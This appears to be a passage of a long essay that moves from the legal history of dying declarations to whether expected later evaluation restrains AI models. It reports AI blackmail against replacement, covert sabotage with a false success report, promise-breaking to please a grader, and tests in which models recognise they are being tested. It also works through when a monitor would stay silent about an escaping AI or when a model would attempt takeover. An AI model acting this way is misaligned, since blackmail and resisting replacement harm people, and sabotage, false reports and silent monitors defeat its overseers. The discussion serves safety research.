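In the later nineteenth century, legislation allowed atheists to affirm, which means promising to tell the truth without appealing to God. Once courts accepted an atheist's word, rejecting it because he was dying would have been odd.

### Whose beliefs the judges questioned

When Justice Clarkson decided *Regina v Kipali-Ikarum* (1967) in the Supreme Court of Papua New Guinea, he found few cases in which a court had examined a dying person's beliefs. In 1829 an English judge rejected the dying words of a four-year-old girl because she could not have had the necessary idea of a future life. In 1840 another court accepted those of a ten-year-old boy who had said he expected to go to hell if he lied. Clarkson found no later case in which a court had checked whether a professed Christian really believed in divine punishment, and none about a dying atheist or agnostic.

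Courts more readily questioned the beliefs of non-Christians. In a Queensland case of 1900, the defence objected to a Muslim's dying declaration, arguing that the court could not assume Islam taught that liars would suffer after death. Chief Justice Griffith admitted the declaration, pointing out that Muslims already testified in British courts after swearing on the Qur'an.

Justice Kriewaldt reached the opposite result for an Aboriginal man in *R v Wadderwarri*, a 1958 Northern Territory case. He told the jury that he would almost certainly have admitted the man's last words if the victim and the accused had been white. He said such evidence was admitted because a white person believes God will punish him for lying just before death. Of Aboriginal people, he said that "we know that they have not that type of belief in the hereafter". He heard no evidence about what this man believed, or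 about Aboriginal beliefs in general.

Five years later, Justice Ollerenshaw followed him in the Supreme Court of Papua New Guinea's *Regina v Madobi-Madogai* (1963). During a fight between villagers in the Trobriand Islands, someone speared a man named Topuludou in the chest. His brother had to ask him a question four times before he answered, and the prosecution wanted to use the answer because it would identify the killer. Ollerenshaw had no doubt that Topuludou knew he was dying, but he excluded the answer. He understood that local people traditionally believed in some kind of existence after death on nearby uninhabited islands, but what little he knew of this belief did not suggest that they expected a judgment.

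If the two judges were right about these beliefs, the victims had less to fear from a lie than a devout Christian would. But both judges neglected Eyre's other reason for trusting the dying. A man dying of a spear wound has little use for worldly gain, whatever he believes about an afterlife. The rulings also made it harder to convict people who had killed Aboriginal Australians or Trobriand Islanders.

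Kriewaldt said he was applying the same rule to everyone, but the Australian Law Reform Commission explained why he wasn't. If the rule required a court to investigate the dead person's beliefs, he should have investigated this man's, especially since many Aboriginal people were sincere Christians. If it didn't, he should have admitted the statement, as he would have for a white victim. The only other possibility was that a different rule applied to Aboriginal people.

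### Why judges stopped asking

In Kipali-Ikarum, a man attacked his wife, Munam-Iara, with an axe handle, and she made a statement about it before she died. She had gone to church but was unbaptised, and Clarkson was not satisfied that she had understood the Christian faith. He admitted her statement anyway. He reasoned that courts in England and Australia did not examine the beliefs of the dying, although many people there had no religion, so he saw no basis for doing it in New Guinea. He left open whether her beliefs might affect how much weight the statement deserved.

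Justice Raine went further in the Supreme Court of Papua New Guinea's *Regina v Ambimp* (1971). The prosecutor wanted to show that the victim, who had died from an arrow wound, was a sincere Christian, but Raine refused to hear the evidence. He saw no difference between a dying man who wants to make peace with the world and a Christian who wants to make peace with God. He also doubted that white people as a whole still believed God would punish them for lying. He later rejected the victim's dying declaration for unrelated reasons.

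Chief Justice Burbury of Tasmania took the same position in *Savage*. The victim had refused to swear on the Bible because she didn't believe in it, though she was willing to swear by Almighty God. Burbury held that courts should never inquire into a dying person's religion and said he would admit her statement even if she were an atheist.

A court still used the older reasoning in 1972. In *Reg v Kaimagali*, Justice Prentice of the Supreme Court of Papua New Guinea admitted a villager's last words partly because the man had gone to a Catholic church every Sunday for a year and was preparing for baptism. The Australian Law Reform Commission later called it "indefensible" to exclude Aboriginal people's dying declarations as a class. It recommended legislation stating that courts could not exclude these declarations because the speaker did not believe in supernatural judgment.

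### The rules now

In US homicide prosecutions and civil cases, Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(2) admits a statement by someone who believed they were about to die, if it concerns the cause or circumstances of the expected death. The drafters accepted that the religious justification "may have lost its conviction for some persons", but thought that "powerful psychological pressures" were clearly present. They offered no evidence that these pressures lead people to tell the truth rather than seek revenge.

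The American exception must also fit the constitutional right of accused people to confront the witnesses against them. *'I'm Dying to Tell You What Happened'* (Nicolas, 2010) describes how the Supreme Court strengthened that right in 2004, so that prosecutors could no longer use an absent witness's formal accusation merely because it seemed reliable. In a footnote, the Court left open whether dying declarations were an exception, and said that any such exception would rest on history. By 2010, nearly all the lower courts that had considered the question had accepted the exception.

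India's evidence statute of 2023, the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, replaced a colonial act of 1872 but kept its rule that a court can hear a dead person's statement about the cause of their death, or the events that led to it, whether or not the speaker expected to die. For example, a woman might write to her sister that her husband had threatened her, without any idea that he would kill her two days later. Indian judges still quote the Latin maxim that a dying person is not presumed to lie, but fear of imminent judgment can't explain why the statute covers a letter like hers.

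Practice varies among other courts. In *Wayne O'Neill v Desmond Roberts* (2023), the Northern Territory Local Court considered, among other things, whether a statement by someone who could not testify was unlikely to be a fabrication. But in the Judiciary of Zambia's *Gilbert Mofya vs The People* (2026), defence counsel still cited Woodcock to argue that nobody had proved the victim expected imminent death when making the statement.

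### How far to trust a dying accusation

A dying person can no longer spend stolen money or avoid prison, but some motives for lying remain. A man may want to use his last chance to send an enemy to prison. A woman whose husband has fatally injured her may say that she fell, because her children would otherwise lose both parents. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore thought that fear of divine punishment would outweigh even the wish for revenge. As Liang and Liang (2001) point out in *Lies on the Lips*, that fear doesn't restrain a speaker who expects no such punishment.

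Prentice gave an example in Kaimagali. In part of Papua New Guinea, people expected a dying man to name whoever had caused his death by sorcery, and his relatives would then arrange to kill that person. A dying village constable gave one name to one group of avengers and a different name to another. Both men were killed, and Prentice dealt with the charges against their alleged killers at the same sittings. The constable may have suspected both men, so the story doesn't prove that he lied, but it shows how much harm a dying man's word can do when listeners accept it without question.

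Honest speakers can also be wrong. Liang and Liang argue that pain, shock and drugs can impair a victim's memory and perception, and that someone with only minutes left may give a one-sided account. Questioning adds to the risk of error. In *R v Charlotte Smith* (1865), an English court held that a dying declaration was admissible even though the victim was answering leading questions. A Kentucky court said in 1880 that a nod or the pressure of a hand could be enough for a declaration. If a policeman asks a barely conscious man "Was it your cousin?", a nod may mean only that he heard the question.

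Even if the victim tells the truth, the jury depends on the person who repeats the statement. Liang and Liang stress that this listener may have misheard, filled gaps in memory or invented the accusation. Fear of judgment may keep the dying person from lying, but the listener is usually in no danger of death.

Both problems arose in *Reg v Pundali* (1973), a case in the Supreme Court of Papua New Guinea. Witnesses connected with the victim's clan testified that he had named two important men from a rival clan before he died of an axe wound. Two other men had reportedly confessed, although their clan may have chosen them to take the blame. An anthropologist told the court that a clan could benefit by implicating a rival's leading men. Justice Wilson had admitted the dying declaration, but the prosecutor dropped the case after the anthropologist testified. The court never established whether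 the accusation was false or, if it was, whether the victim or the witnesses had made it up.

Lau is more favourable to the exception than most legal scholars. He quotes Aviva Orenstein, who calls it "the laughing stock of hearsay exceptions", and notes that the judge Richard Posner called the federal rule a fossil. Lau argues that critics have mostly assumed there is no scientific case for the reliability of dying declarations. His review sorts the statements into types and uses existing research to offer a modern justification. This is a useful correction to Liang and Liang, who show many ways a declaration could be wrong but not how often that happens.

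The direct evidence on false dying declarations is mostly individual cases, which can't supply an error rate. A reliable rate would be hard to calculate because researchers would need independent proof of who the killer was, such as video or DNA, and prosecutors rely most on dying declarations when they lack such proof. If video clears the person the victim named, there may be no trial, so a count based on trials would miss some of the clearest errors. The experiments in which reminders of death reduced lying are no substitute, because the participants were healthy and had no enemy to accuse.

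### What the rule's survival can and can't show

Courts have relied on dying declarations for centuries. Even if nearly all the declarations were true, that would not be good evidence that fear of judgment keeps people honest, because we would expect much the same honesty from people who had no worldly motive to lie. The table applies the deterrence inequality to two dying people. One expects to lose 25 after death by lying, like the man in the earlier example who thought judgment only 5% likely, and the other expects no judgment.

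| What the speaker gains by a false accusation | Speaker who expects to lose 25 | Speaker who expects no judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tells the truth | Has no reason to lie |
| Revenge worth 10 | Tells the truth | Lies |
| Revenge worth 40 | Lies | Lies |

Fear of judgment makes a clear difference only in the middle row, where the speaker has a motive to lie and the expected punishment outweighs it. A court that mostly hears from victims with no motive to lie will find believers and unbelievers about equally honest. To learn whether the fear matters, researchers would have to compare believers and unbelievers who had a similar grudge against someone other than the killer. Courts have never collected that information, and since *Savage* and *Ambimp* they have had less reason to ask about belief.

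Courts also have a practical reason to keep the exception. The victim is often the only eyewitness to a murder, so excluding the victim's words could let the killer go free. *Her Last Words* defends a limited exception partly because it is one of the few ways for a court to hear from a woman killed by an abusive partner. A court that doubts dying people are especially honest still has this reason to hear the statement and test it against other evidence.

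The limits of the common-law exception suggest that necessity mattered at least as much as trust. The exception covered only a dying woman's statements about the cause of her death, and only at a trial for killing her, even though fear of God should make her just as truthful about her debts. If she said on her deathbed that she had repaid a loan, her heirs could not rely on the exception to use her words against the lender.

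## Would expecting later evaluation restrain an artificial agent? The argument

A witness dies only once, so a court can at least ask whether he knew the end was near. It is harder to say when an AI model reaches its last chance to cheat, because its developer runs many copies of it. A developer trains a large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, by adjusting billions of numbers called weights, and every copy uses the same weights. One copy may be repairing a program while another answers a question about tax law.

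The final period for a single copy might be the end of a task, after which it receives no further score, or the end of a conversation, after which it remembers nothing unless someone has saved the conversation. For the model as a whole, it might be deprecation, when the developer withdraws the model from use. But something the model values may outlast all of these endings. A model "values" something here if its choices consistently favour it, whether or not the model has feelings. When a conversation ends, the same weights keep running elsewhere. After deprecation, the developer may store the weights, run them again years later, or grant a wish the model expressed. The model's goals may also succeed or fail without it, as a person's business may after their death.

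Revival is the closest parallel to an afterlife, because the consequences could fall on the same weights that produced the wrongdoing. But as with rebirth, the prospect matters little to a copy that doesn't regard a later copy as itself.

### Three kinds of agent

Suppose a model is writing a safety report and could raise its score by hiding a failed test, a gain *g* that it values at 10. Under the deterrence inequality, a later evaluation deters the model if *g* < *c*(1 − *r*)*S*. Here *c* is the model's confidence that someone will carry out the evaluation and act on the result, *r* is the chance that the evaluators miss or excuse the act, and *S* is the loss of something the model values.

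A task-bound agent values only the reward for its current task, meaning the score that training uses to strengthen or weaken its behaviour. An evaluation next year can't take away anything it values, so *S* is zero and the agent hides the failed test however sure it is that auditors will find out. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test that could expose such an agent. Developers honestly offer the model full control over its own score inside a sealed system. In theory, a task-bound agent takes the maximum score even though it knows that the developers will then refuse to deploy it.

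Whether later evaluation restrains an agent depends heavily on where the agent thinks the task ends. The essay defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which may not match a single conversation. If a company scores a month of work as a whole, an audit in the fourth week falls inside the episode and can deter cheating in the first. But a longer episode also gives the agent more time to seize control of the scoring.

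A developer could instead reward the agent now for what later evaluators will probably find. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) suggests a chain of short-term forecasts. The agent's reward this week depends on what a forecaster expects the auditors to conclude. Next week the developer scores that forecaster against a newer forecast, and so on until it scores the last forecaster against the auditors' verdict. Neither the agent nor any forecaster has to care about anything more than a week away. Similarly, a dying man who plans to sell his shares tomorrow has reason to care how buyers expect the company to do after his death. But anyone who can manipulate the forecasts can also manipulate the agent.

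A far-sighted agent values reward or influence beyond the current task. It might want high scores for all future copies, or it might want its habits of thought to keep shaping the work of deployed models. Suppose it thinks an audit is 50% likely, thinks the auditors would have a 20% chance of missing a failed test it had hidden, and would lose 40 if they found it. It expects to lose 0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = 16 by hiding the test, so it reports the failure. If it thinks an audit is only 25% likely, the expected loss falls to 8, and it hides the test.

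A principled agent reports the failed test because it will not deceive the people who rely on the report. Expecting an audit doesn't make it more honest, and expecting judgment would likewise have made no difference to the naturally just unbelievers in Plato's *Laws*. Evaluation can still correct such an agent's mistakes.

Real models probably have a mix of motives, and Redwood Research points out that even minor ones can matter. Some reward-seeking models may stop pursuing high scores once they are confident that nobody is training them. Their other motives would then guide their behavior, so a slightly virtuous model might behave better and a slightly power-hungry one worse. Later evaluation could restrain the power-hungry model, but only if that model had goals beyond the present task.

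### What happens to a retired model now

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every model the company releases publicly or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also promises to interview each model when it deprecates it, record its preferences about future models, and store the transcripts. It does not promise to act on those preferences. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* dates the announcement to November 4 and notes that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed it but wanted Anthropic to do more.

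One of Anthropic's reasons concerns the final period. In fictional tests, its model Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means but turned to harmful ones when the test left it no others. Anthropic also gives reasons unrelated to misconduct, such as research on old models, users' attachment to them, and the possibility that models have interests.

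In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more help to users who would miss a particular model, and the company did some of both. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) describes the first full retirement under the new policy, on January 5, 2026. Opus 3 asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays planned for at least three months. Staff review the essays but don't edit them. Paying users can still talk to the model, and others can apply for access. Anthropic has not promised the same to every model, because the cost of serving old models rises roughly in proportion to their number.

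Anthropic keeps the weights whether the model behaved well or badly, and it grants wishes without first reviewing the model's past work, so none of this amounts to a judgment, and the promise doesn't raise *S*. It does lower *g*, the gain from resisting retirement, because a model that wants to survive in some form can expect its weights to survive anyway. Belief in a heaven open to everyone may similarly calm a dying man without making him more honest.

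Anthropic could make preservation depend on good conduct, but this might bring back the fear that the promise was meant to remove. A model that had already cheated and expected deletion would have nothing more to lose by resisting. Cyprian defended late pardon for much the same reason. The essay *Model weight preservation* welcomes Anthropic's commitments as a precedent, but doubts that storing weights does much good directly and finds the case for storing them philosophically difficult. The promise can reassure a model only if the model cares what happens to a file that might never be run again.

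### Payment after an investigation

*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2025) contains a proposal much closer to posthumous judgment. It concerns "schemers", models that pretend to cooperate while secretly pursuing goals their developers don't share. An early schemer has less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. It also expects more capable models to replace it soon, so it may have little to lose by making a deal.

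The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. In return, the model would stop sabotaging safety research, report security holes, and show how it had been deceiving people. Most of the money would stay invested until investigators had better tools for understanding AI motives. They would then examine the stored records to see whether the model had kept the agreement. If it had cheated, it would lose the payment as punishment. Otherwise, it could direct the money to any harmless purpose, such as a charity, research, or computing time for copies of itself.

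The scheme needs a foundation partly because an AI model is not a legal person and can't sue for breach of contract. The model also has to know about the deal while it works, although it normally forgets each conversation. The developer could put a summary into later prompts or train the model on documents about the deal. Stastny and colleagues think training is probably better. They concede that payment after a long investigation would not motivate a model that strongly prefers immediate rewards.

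This remedy also gives the developer a last chance to cheat. Once a model has done its work and left service, it can't retaliate if the developer keeps the money. Medieval guild members who owed prayers to a dead colleague were in the same position as the developer. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) notes that a model may doubt a promise most when the developer is about to stop depending on its trust. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* concentrates on deals that the parties need not repeat, where the developer has no later deals with the same model to protect.

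Independent trustees reduce the temptation because the developer gives them the money before the model does the work. Later models may also learn how the developer treated earlier ones. Stastny and colleagues recommend paying a model immediately whenever it can show at once that it has improved, which would build a record of kept promises before larger, longer-term ones came due.

### The danger of an agent that looks far ahead

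Training task-bound models to care about the distant future, so that later evaluation can restrain them, could make them more dangerous. A task-bound agent has little reason to hide its motives for a later benefit, and it will often cheat openly enough for developers to notice. An agent that wants to remain in use has a reason to pass every test and wait until it can safely act on its motives.

The difference also matters when one copy of a model monitors another. A task-bound monitor reports a copy that breaks the rules if reporting earns it a reward. A monitor that wants the model to stay in service may keep quiet, because a report could lead the developer to withdraw them both. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* raises the related concern that training may be less able to correct models that please their overseers now to achieve something else later. Whether this is true remains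 an open question.

A far-sighted agent may also try to please the wrong judge. In February 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research published an essay titled "Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?" In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published that May, he considers it plausible but quite uncertain that they will. Whoever holds power in the future could reward past AI behaviour with few resources, perhaps by running an old model again and giving it high scores. A model that expects this may serve the people or machines it thinks will hold power, even if they have never contacted it.

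Suppose an AI monitor sees another AI copying itself onto an outside computer. The monitor thinks there is a 70% chance that its developer will stay in control and later give it a reward worth 10 for reporting the escape, and a 30% chance that the escaping AI will take power and give it a reward worth 30 for staying silent. Reporting is worth 7 on average and silence is worth 9, so the monitor stays silent. If it put the developer's chance at 80%, reporting would be worth 8 and silence 6, so it would report. The same concern for later rewards can therefore produce loyalty or betrayal, depending on how likely the monitor thinks each side is to win. A monitor that cared only about its assigned task would ignore both rewards.

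#### Judges outside the world

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes how an AI might behave well even if nobody has built anything to judge it. If it thinks it may be living in a computer simulation, it might cooperate in case the simulators are testing it and will reward good conduct. As in Pascal's wager, the AI could act on this possibility even if it doubted that the simulators existed.

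Bostrom's argument also inherits the problem of rival judges. Redwood Research mentions Joe Carlsmith's suggestion that an AI might suspect its simulator is a future AI that has already seized power. That simulator might reward AIs that help with a takeover. Stastny and colleagues add that an AI could believe it is in a simulation without knowing how that should affect its actions. If it thinks helpful and hostile simulators are equally likely and equally generous, their rewards cancel out. The argument therefore restrains an AI only if the AI has some reason to think that the simulators want what its developers want, which the developers can at least state openly.

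### Answers to the objection

One answer is that a deal with a schemer doesn't create its long-term goals. If the model already plans for the distant future, offering it a peaceful way to get some of what it wants may be safer than offering it nothing. This is a good defence of deals as a backup when training has gone wrong, but not of training a task-bound model to care about later verdicts. Publicity about deals might also influence models that aren't scheming. Stastny and colleagues warn that later models could read about the offers and ask for a deal despite having nothing to trade.

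Another answer is to satisfy a model's inexpensive wishes quickly, so that it has less reason to look for a better offer. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying nearly all of these wishes, as long as developers don't catch the model undermining their control. In the simplest version, the model tries to take over only if it thinks its chance of success exceeds the share of its wishes that developers offer to satisfy, multiplied by its confidence that they will keep their word.

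| Share of its wishes that cooperation satisfies | Confidence that developers will pay | Chance of success needed to make a takeover worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | above about 94% |
| 99% | 50% | above about 50% |
| 50% | 95% | above about 48% |

If a model doubts the developers' promise, a takeover becomes almost as attractive to it as if they had halved what they offered. But the calculation covers only wishes that developers can easily satisfy. If a model also has ambitions that they can't satisfy, granting the easy wishes may leave those ambitions to determine its behavior. Mallen also warns that the method won't restrain a vastly superhuman model that is confident its takeover would succeed.

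Developers also have to find out what a model wants. Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a guaranteed gift to charity and a 90% chance of "whatever cheap thing you want most". In one of two trials it reluctantly chose the gift, and in the other it refused to choose. He paid the money. The model generally denied having preferences of its own, but two conversations can't show whether it had none or was reluctant to reveal them. If it wanted nothing for itself, a promise of later payment would not influence it.

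The same essay lists motives that respond to distant rewards as hard to satisfy, since a developer has little control over what happens far away or long afterwards. This counts against using later evaluation as a model's main incentive, because it would encourage the model to care about the kind of reward its developer is least able to guarantee, while rivals could promise more.

A more direct answer is to train models to ignore offers from anyone except the developer. In one method that Redwood Research describes, the developer trains several copies of a model in situations that look the same but have scoring rules written by different people. The developer would deploy only the copy trained on the developer's rules, and would make this policy credible to the model. The model then has reason to follow those rules even when it can imagine somebody else's. Developers could also guard against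 future bribery by deleting a monitor's records, so that nobody could later find and reward a particular piece of work. But a later audit needs those records, so deleting them would also weaken later evaluation.

### A company in the place of God

A believer in judgment after death has to accept that someone sees the act, keeps the record, cares about the wrong, punishes the right person, and can't be escaped. A company meets these conditions unevenly, but unlike a divine judge, it can show that it keeps its promises. No one returns from the dead to confirm the judgment, but a new model can learn from its training data that Anthropic kept Opus 3 available and published its essays. If a foundation paid a retired model as promised, later models could learn about that too.

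Unlike God, the company knows only what its records contain and what its tools can find in them. If auditors would detect one in five hidden test results, a model certain of the audit would give up a gain of 10 only if it stood to lose more than 50 if caught. Better tools may later expose acts that look innocent today, which is why Stastny and colleagues want to preserve the model's weights, important conversations and actions. But an unrecorded act may stay hidden for good, so a model clever enough to know which records the company keeps would know where to cheat.

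A company can also go bankrupt, change owners or lose interest. If it has a 3% chance of disappearing each year, its chance of surviving twenty years is about 54%, so a model can't be more than 54% confident of a verdict due then unless someone else takes over the duty. Anthropic promises to keep weights for its own lifetime "at minimum", which leaves open what would happen to them afterwards. A separate foundation could outlive the developer, but its trustees might also fail.

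Believers usually assume that God knows what they did and why, so they can't hope to deceive him, but a developer may mistake an honest report for disloyalty or reward a polished falsehood. A model that expects punishment for confessing therefore has a reason to lie. Redwood Research warns that if developers withdraw every model that reveals bad motives, they will be left with models that have the same motives but don't reveal them. Repeated training against visible cheating can have a similar effect.

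Punishing the right party is also harder. If one copy hides a test result and the developer deletes the weights, every honest copy is deleted too. A copy that cares only about its own conversation loses nothing, because that conversation has already ended. The threat may deter a model that cares about all its copies, but such a model also has a reason to protect the guilty one.

### Does the judgment have to be real?

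A false belief in later evaluation would restrain a far-sighted model as effectively as a true belief, for as long as the model held it. A developer might therefore be tempted to invent a future evaluation. Developers are unusually able to do this because they choose much of what the model reads and can train it on false documents. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), by Lukas Finnveden, describes this as a very vulnerable position for AIs and treats it as an obstacle to making promises that AIs can believe.

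Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* explains how existing practice makes this worse. Developers routinely lie to models in safety tests, for example by telling them they work at an invented company. A model that receives a genuine offer may reasonably suspect another test. Suppose nine in ten of the offers it might receive are fictional and it can't tell which. A real payment worth 100 then counts for only 10. If the company marked its genuine offers in a way nobody else could copy, and never lied in those messages, the model's confidence in them might rise to 90%. The same payment would then count for 90 without the company spending any more money.

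In *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden proposes that companies publish a policy on when they will be honest with models. He does not ask them to stop using fiction in tests. He argues that they could keep most of the benefit of deception by telling models that some of what they have read about certain subjects is false, without saying which parts. Models would remain uncertain about those subjects but could still trust a promise made under the policy. Stastny and colleagues similarly suggest that developers never lie in prompts containing a marker that only developers can produce.

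Stastny and colleagues argue that developers may still need promises even if they can use false beliefs to control models. That control might be enough to stop an early model from attempting a takeover, but not to get useful safety work from it or to control its successors. The developer would then have lost its credibility without solving the larger problem. Redwood Research adds that a model with false beliefs about who will hold power may give bad strategic advice. It also expects advanced models to keep learning while they work, which would give them more chances to discover the lie.

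An honest promise may still be too small. *Being honest with AIs* proposes promising that if an AI gives something up to help people and they later learn of it, they will try to share the benefits so that it doesn't regret helping. The essay acknowledges that a company would probably have to cap the payment. An AI that gave up an 80% chance of taking over the world could not expect anything equally valuable in return. One commenter also doubted that good faith would be enough, saying he couldn't lend a million dollars without a contract, even to people he trusted.

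## Experiments on AI models that expect to be judged

Researchers can't randomly assign people to believe in hell, but they can train copies of one AI model to hold different beliefs about who is judging them, give each copy the same chance to cheat, and count how often it does. The judge in these experiments is usually a tester or a scoring program that acts during the task or just after it. The experiments therefore show whether expecting a judge changes a model's conduct, but they are only indirect evidence about the effect of expecting judgment after a model is retired.

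### How researchers tell that a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. Many models write their reasoning before they answer, and the simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often they mention a test there. Researchers can also look for signs of it inside the model with a probe, a simple formula that classifies the numbers the model computes as it reads.

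Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used both methods on six models with public weights. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, in which one prompt suggested that the model was talking to a real user and the other suggested an evaluator. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal numbers for the two kinds of prompt, which they could then use to score how test-like any new prompt was.

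Given one question from an honesty test and one message from an ordinary conversation, the best probe for each model picked out the test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Test questions also differ from ordinary messages in style and subject, so the probes may have partly detected those differences.

At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the probe's score for a question barely predicted whether the model would voice suspicion. Heidari and colleagues then altered the signal directly in four of the models, pushing their internal numbers towards the test-like end of the scale while the models wrote. This made the models mention tests more often. The signal can therefore affect what a model writes, but the experiment does not show that a model behaves better when the signal is stronger.

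Commercial models show a similar gap between their internal activity and what they write. According to hugobowne's unofficial summary of the system card (safety report) in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview voiced suspicion of being tested in 1.1% of turns in test conversations, and its internal activity suggested unspoken suspicion in another 6.5%. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices suspicion significantly more often than earlier models did.

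Greater evaluation awareness makes good test results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. GPT-6 Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also received 34 flags for serious misconduct, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra might have behaved better because it more often suspected a test, but when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is fairly good evidence of a real improvement, but it is weakened by OpenAI's finding that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. Astra may therefore have suspected a test in some of the remaining tasks without writing it down.

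### Blackmail and the belief in a test

The best-known evidence that models behave better when they suspect a test comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic. In its main scenario, a model working for an invented company learns that an executive is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. The model is close to a final period, because it can do nothing more at the company once it is replaced. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs.

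The researchers then added a notice that the model was either in an evaluation or in real use and should work out which before acting. In 500 runs, Opus 4 wrote that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and that the situation was real 21.4% of the time. It took no position in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

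Anthropic did not assign these beliefs at random, so they may not explain the whole difference. Some other factor could have led the model both to call the situation real and to blackmail someone, such as taking the threat of replacement more seriously in a particular run. Anthropic also acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect what drives its behavior. Still, the difference is large and in the direction that deterrence would predict.

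Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, meaning that none of them blackmailed anyone. But in a passage of Haiku 4.5's system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to give full results for the blackmail scenarios and similar ones, because the model had often written that it was in a test and Anthropic did not trust its behavior to represent what it would do in a real emergency. A perfect score is weak evidence of restraint outside the test if the model recognises that it is being tested.

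Anthropic's training experiments are more informative, because they compare different ways of training a model to behave well. When researchers trained a model on examples of good conduct in situations very similar to the tests, its rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples to include the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised people facing their own dilemmas, worked equally well. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios.

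Models that suspect a test don't always behave better. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 12 newer models in a simulated AI company that was about to remove part of another model's capacity for introspection. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, having objected and been overruled, secretly replaced a file so that the procedure would run but change nothing, then reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked directly whether the summary had left out any changes.

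Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and in 4 of the other 8. There were too few runs to show that suspicion made sabotage more likely, but there is no sign that it restrained the model. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did. Lynch and colleagues point out that they developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may have suited that model's weaknesses better than the others'.

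### What the grader wants

A study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research avoids the main weakness of the blackmail comparison, because the researchers chose what each model would believe. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run. The run used reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's work and training strengthens whatever scores well. It included no safety training, so these versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

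The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Training the models to hold these beliefs had an advantage over stating them in a prompt, because models sometimes recognise a stated preference as a trap and choose the answer they think the testers want.

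A model that learns only that graders like honesty may infer that everyone does, and then behave honestly to please its users. Using two sets of documents also solved this problem. The documents describe a grader and company leaders who want different things, so the model's choice shows which of them it follows.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool during a coding task that it could finish only by breaking the promise.

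| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, the late version recalled that the company's leaders treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, described its own plan as "explicit deception", and carried it out.

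The right-hand results are more hopeful. When the grader seemed to reward honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one did. Further training had made the model more responsive to its grader, so whether it behaved better or worse depended on what the grader seemed to reward. Because this kind of agent serves whatever it expects its judge to reward, a developer who promises later evaluation has to be careful about what the evaluators will count as good work. If a model learns that they prefer impressive results to honest ones, the promise of evaluation may lead it to cheat.

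A second test, in which the model could finish only by falsifying a report, gave a similar result, as did a test of coding style, which involved no moral choice. The researchers told models, for example, that the grader preferred one way of writing a loop and users preferred another. Across 14 kinds of task, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, though the trend was weak or uncertain on some tasks.

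Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leaders respectively. It correctly identified the copies trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leaders. It was less reliable for the copy trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They think that copy's training was less successful. Either way, the method gives better evidence of changes in one model than of its exact loyalties.

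The study can't show whether the late version wants high scores for their own sake or to achieve something later. The difference would matter after retirement because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that pleases graders only to protect another goal has no reason to continue once the graders can no longer affect anything it cares about.

### Tests that seem to have no victims

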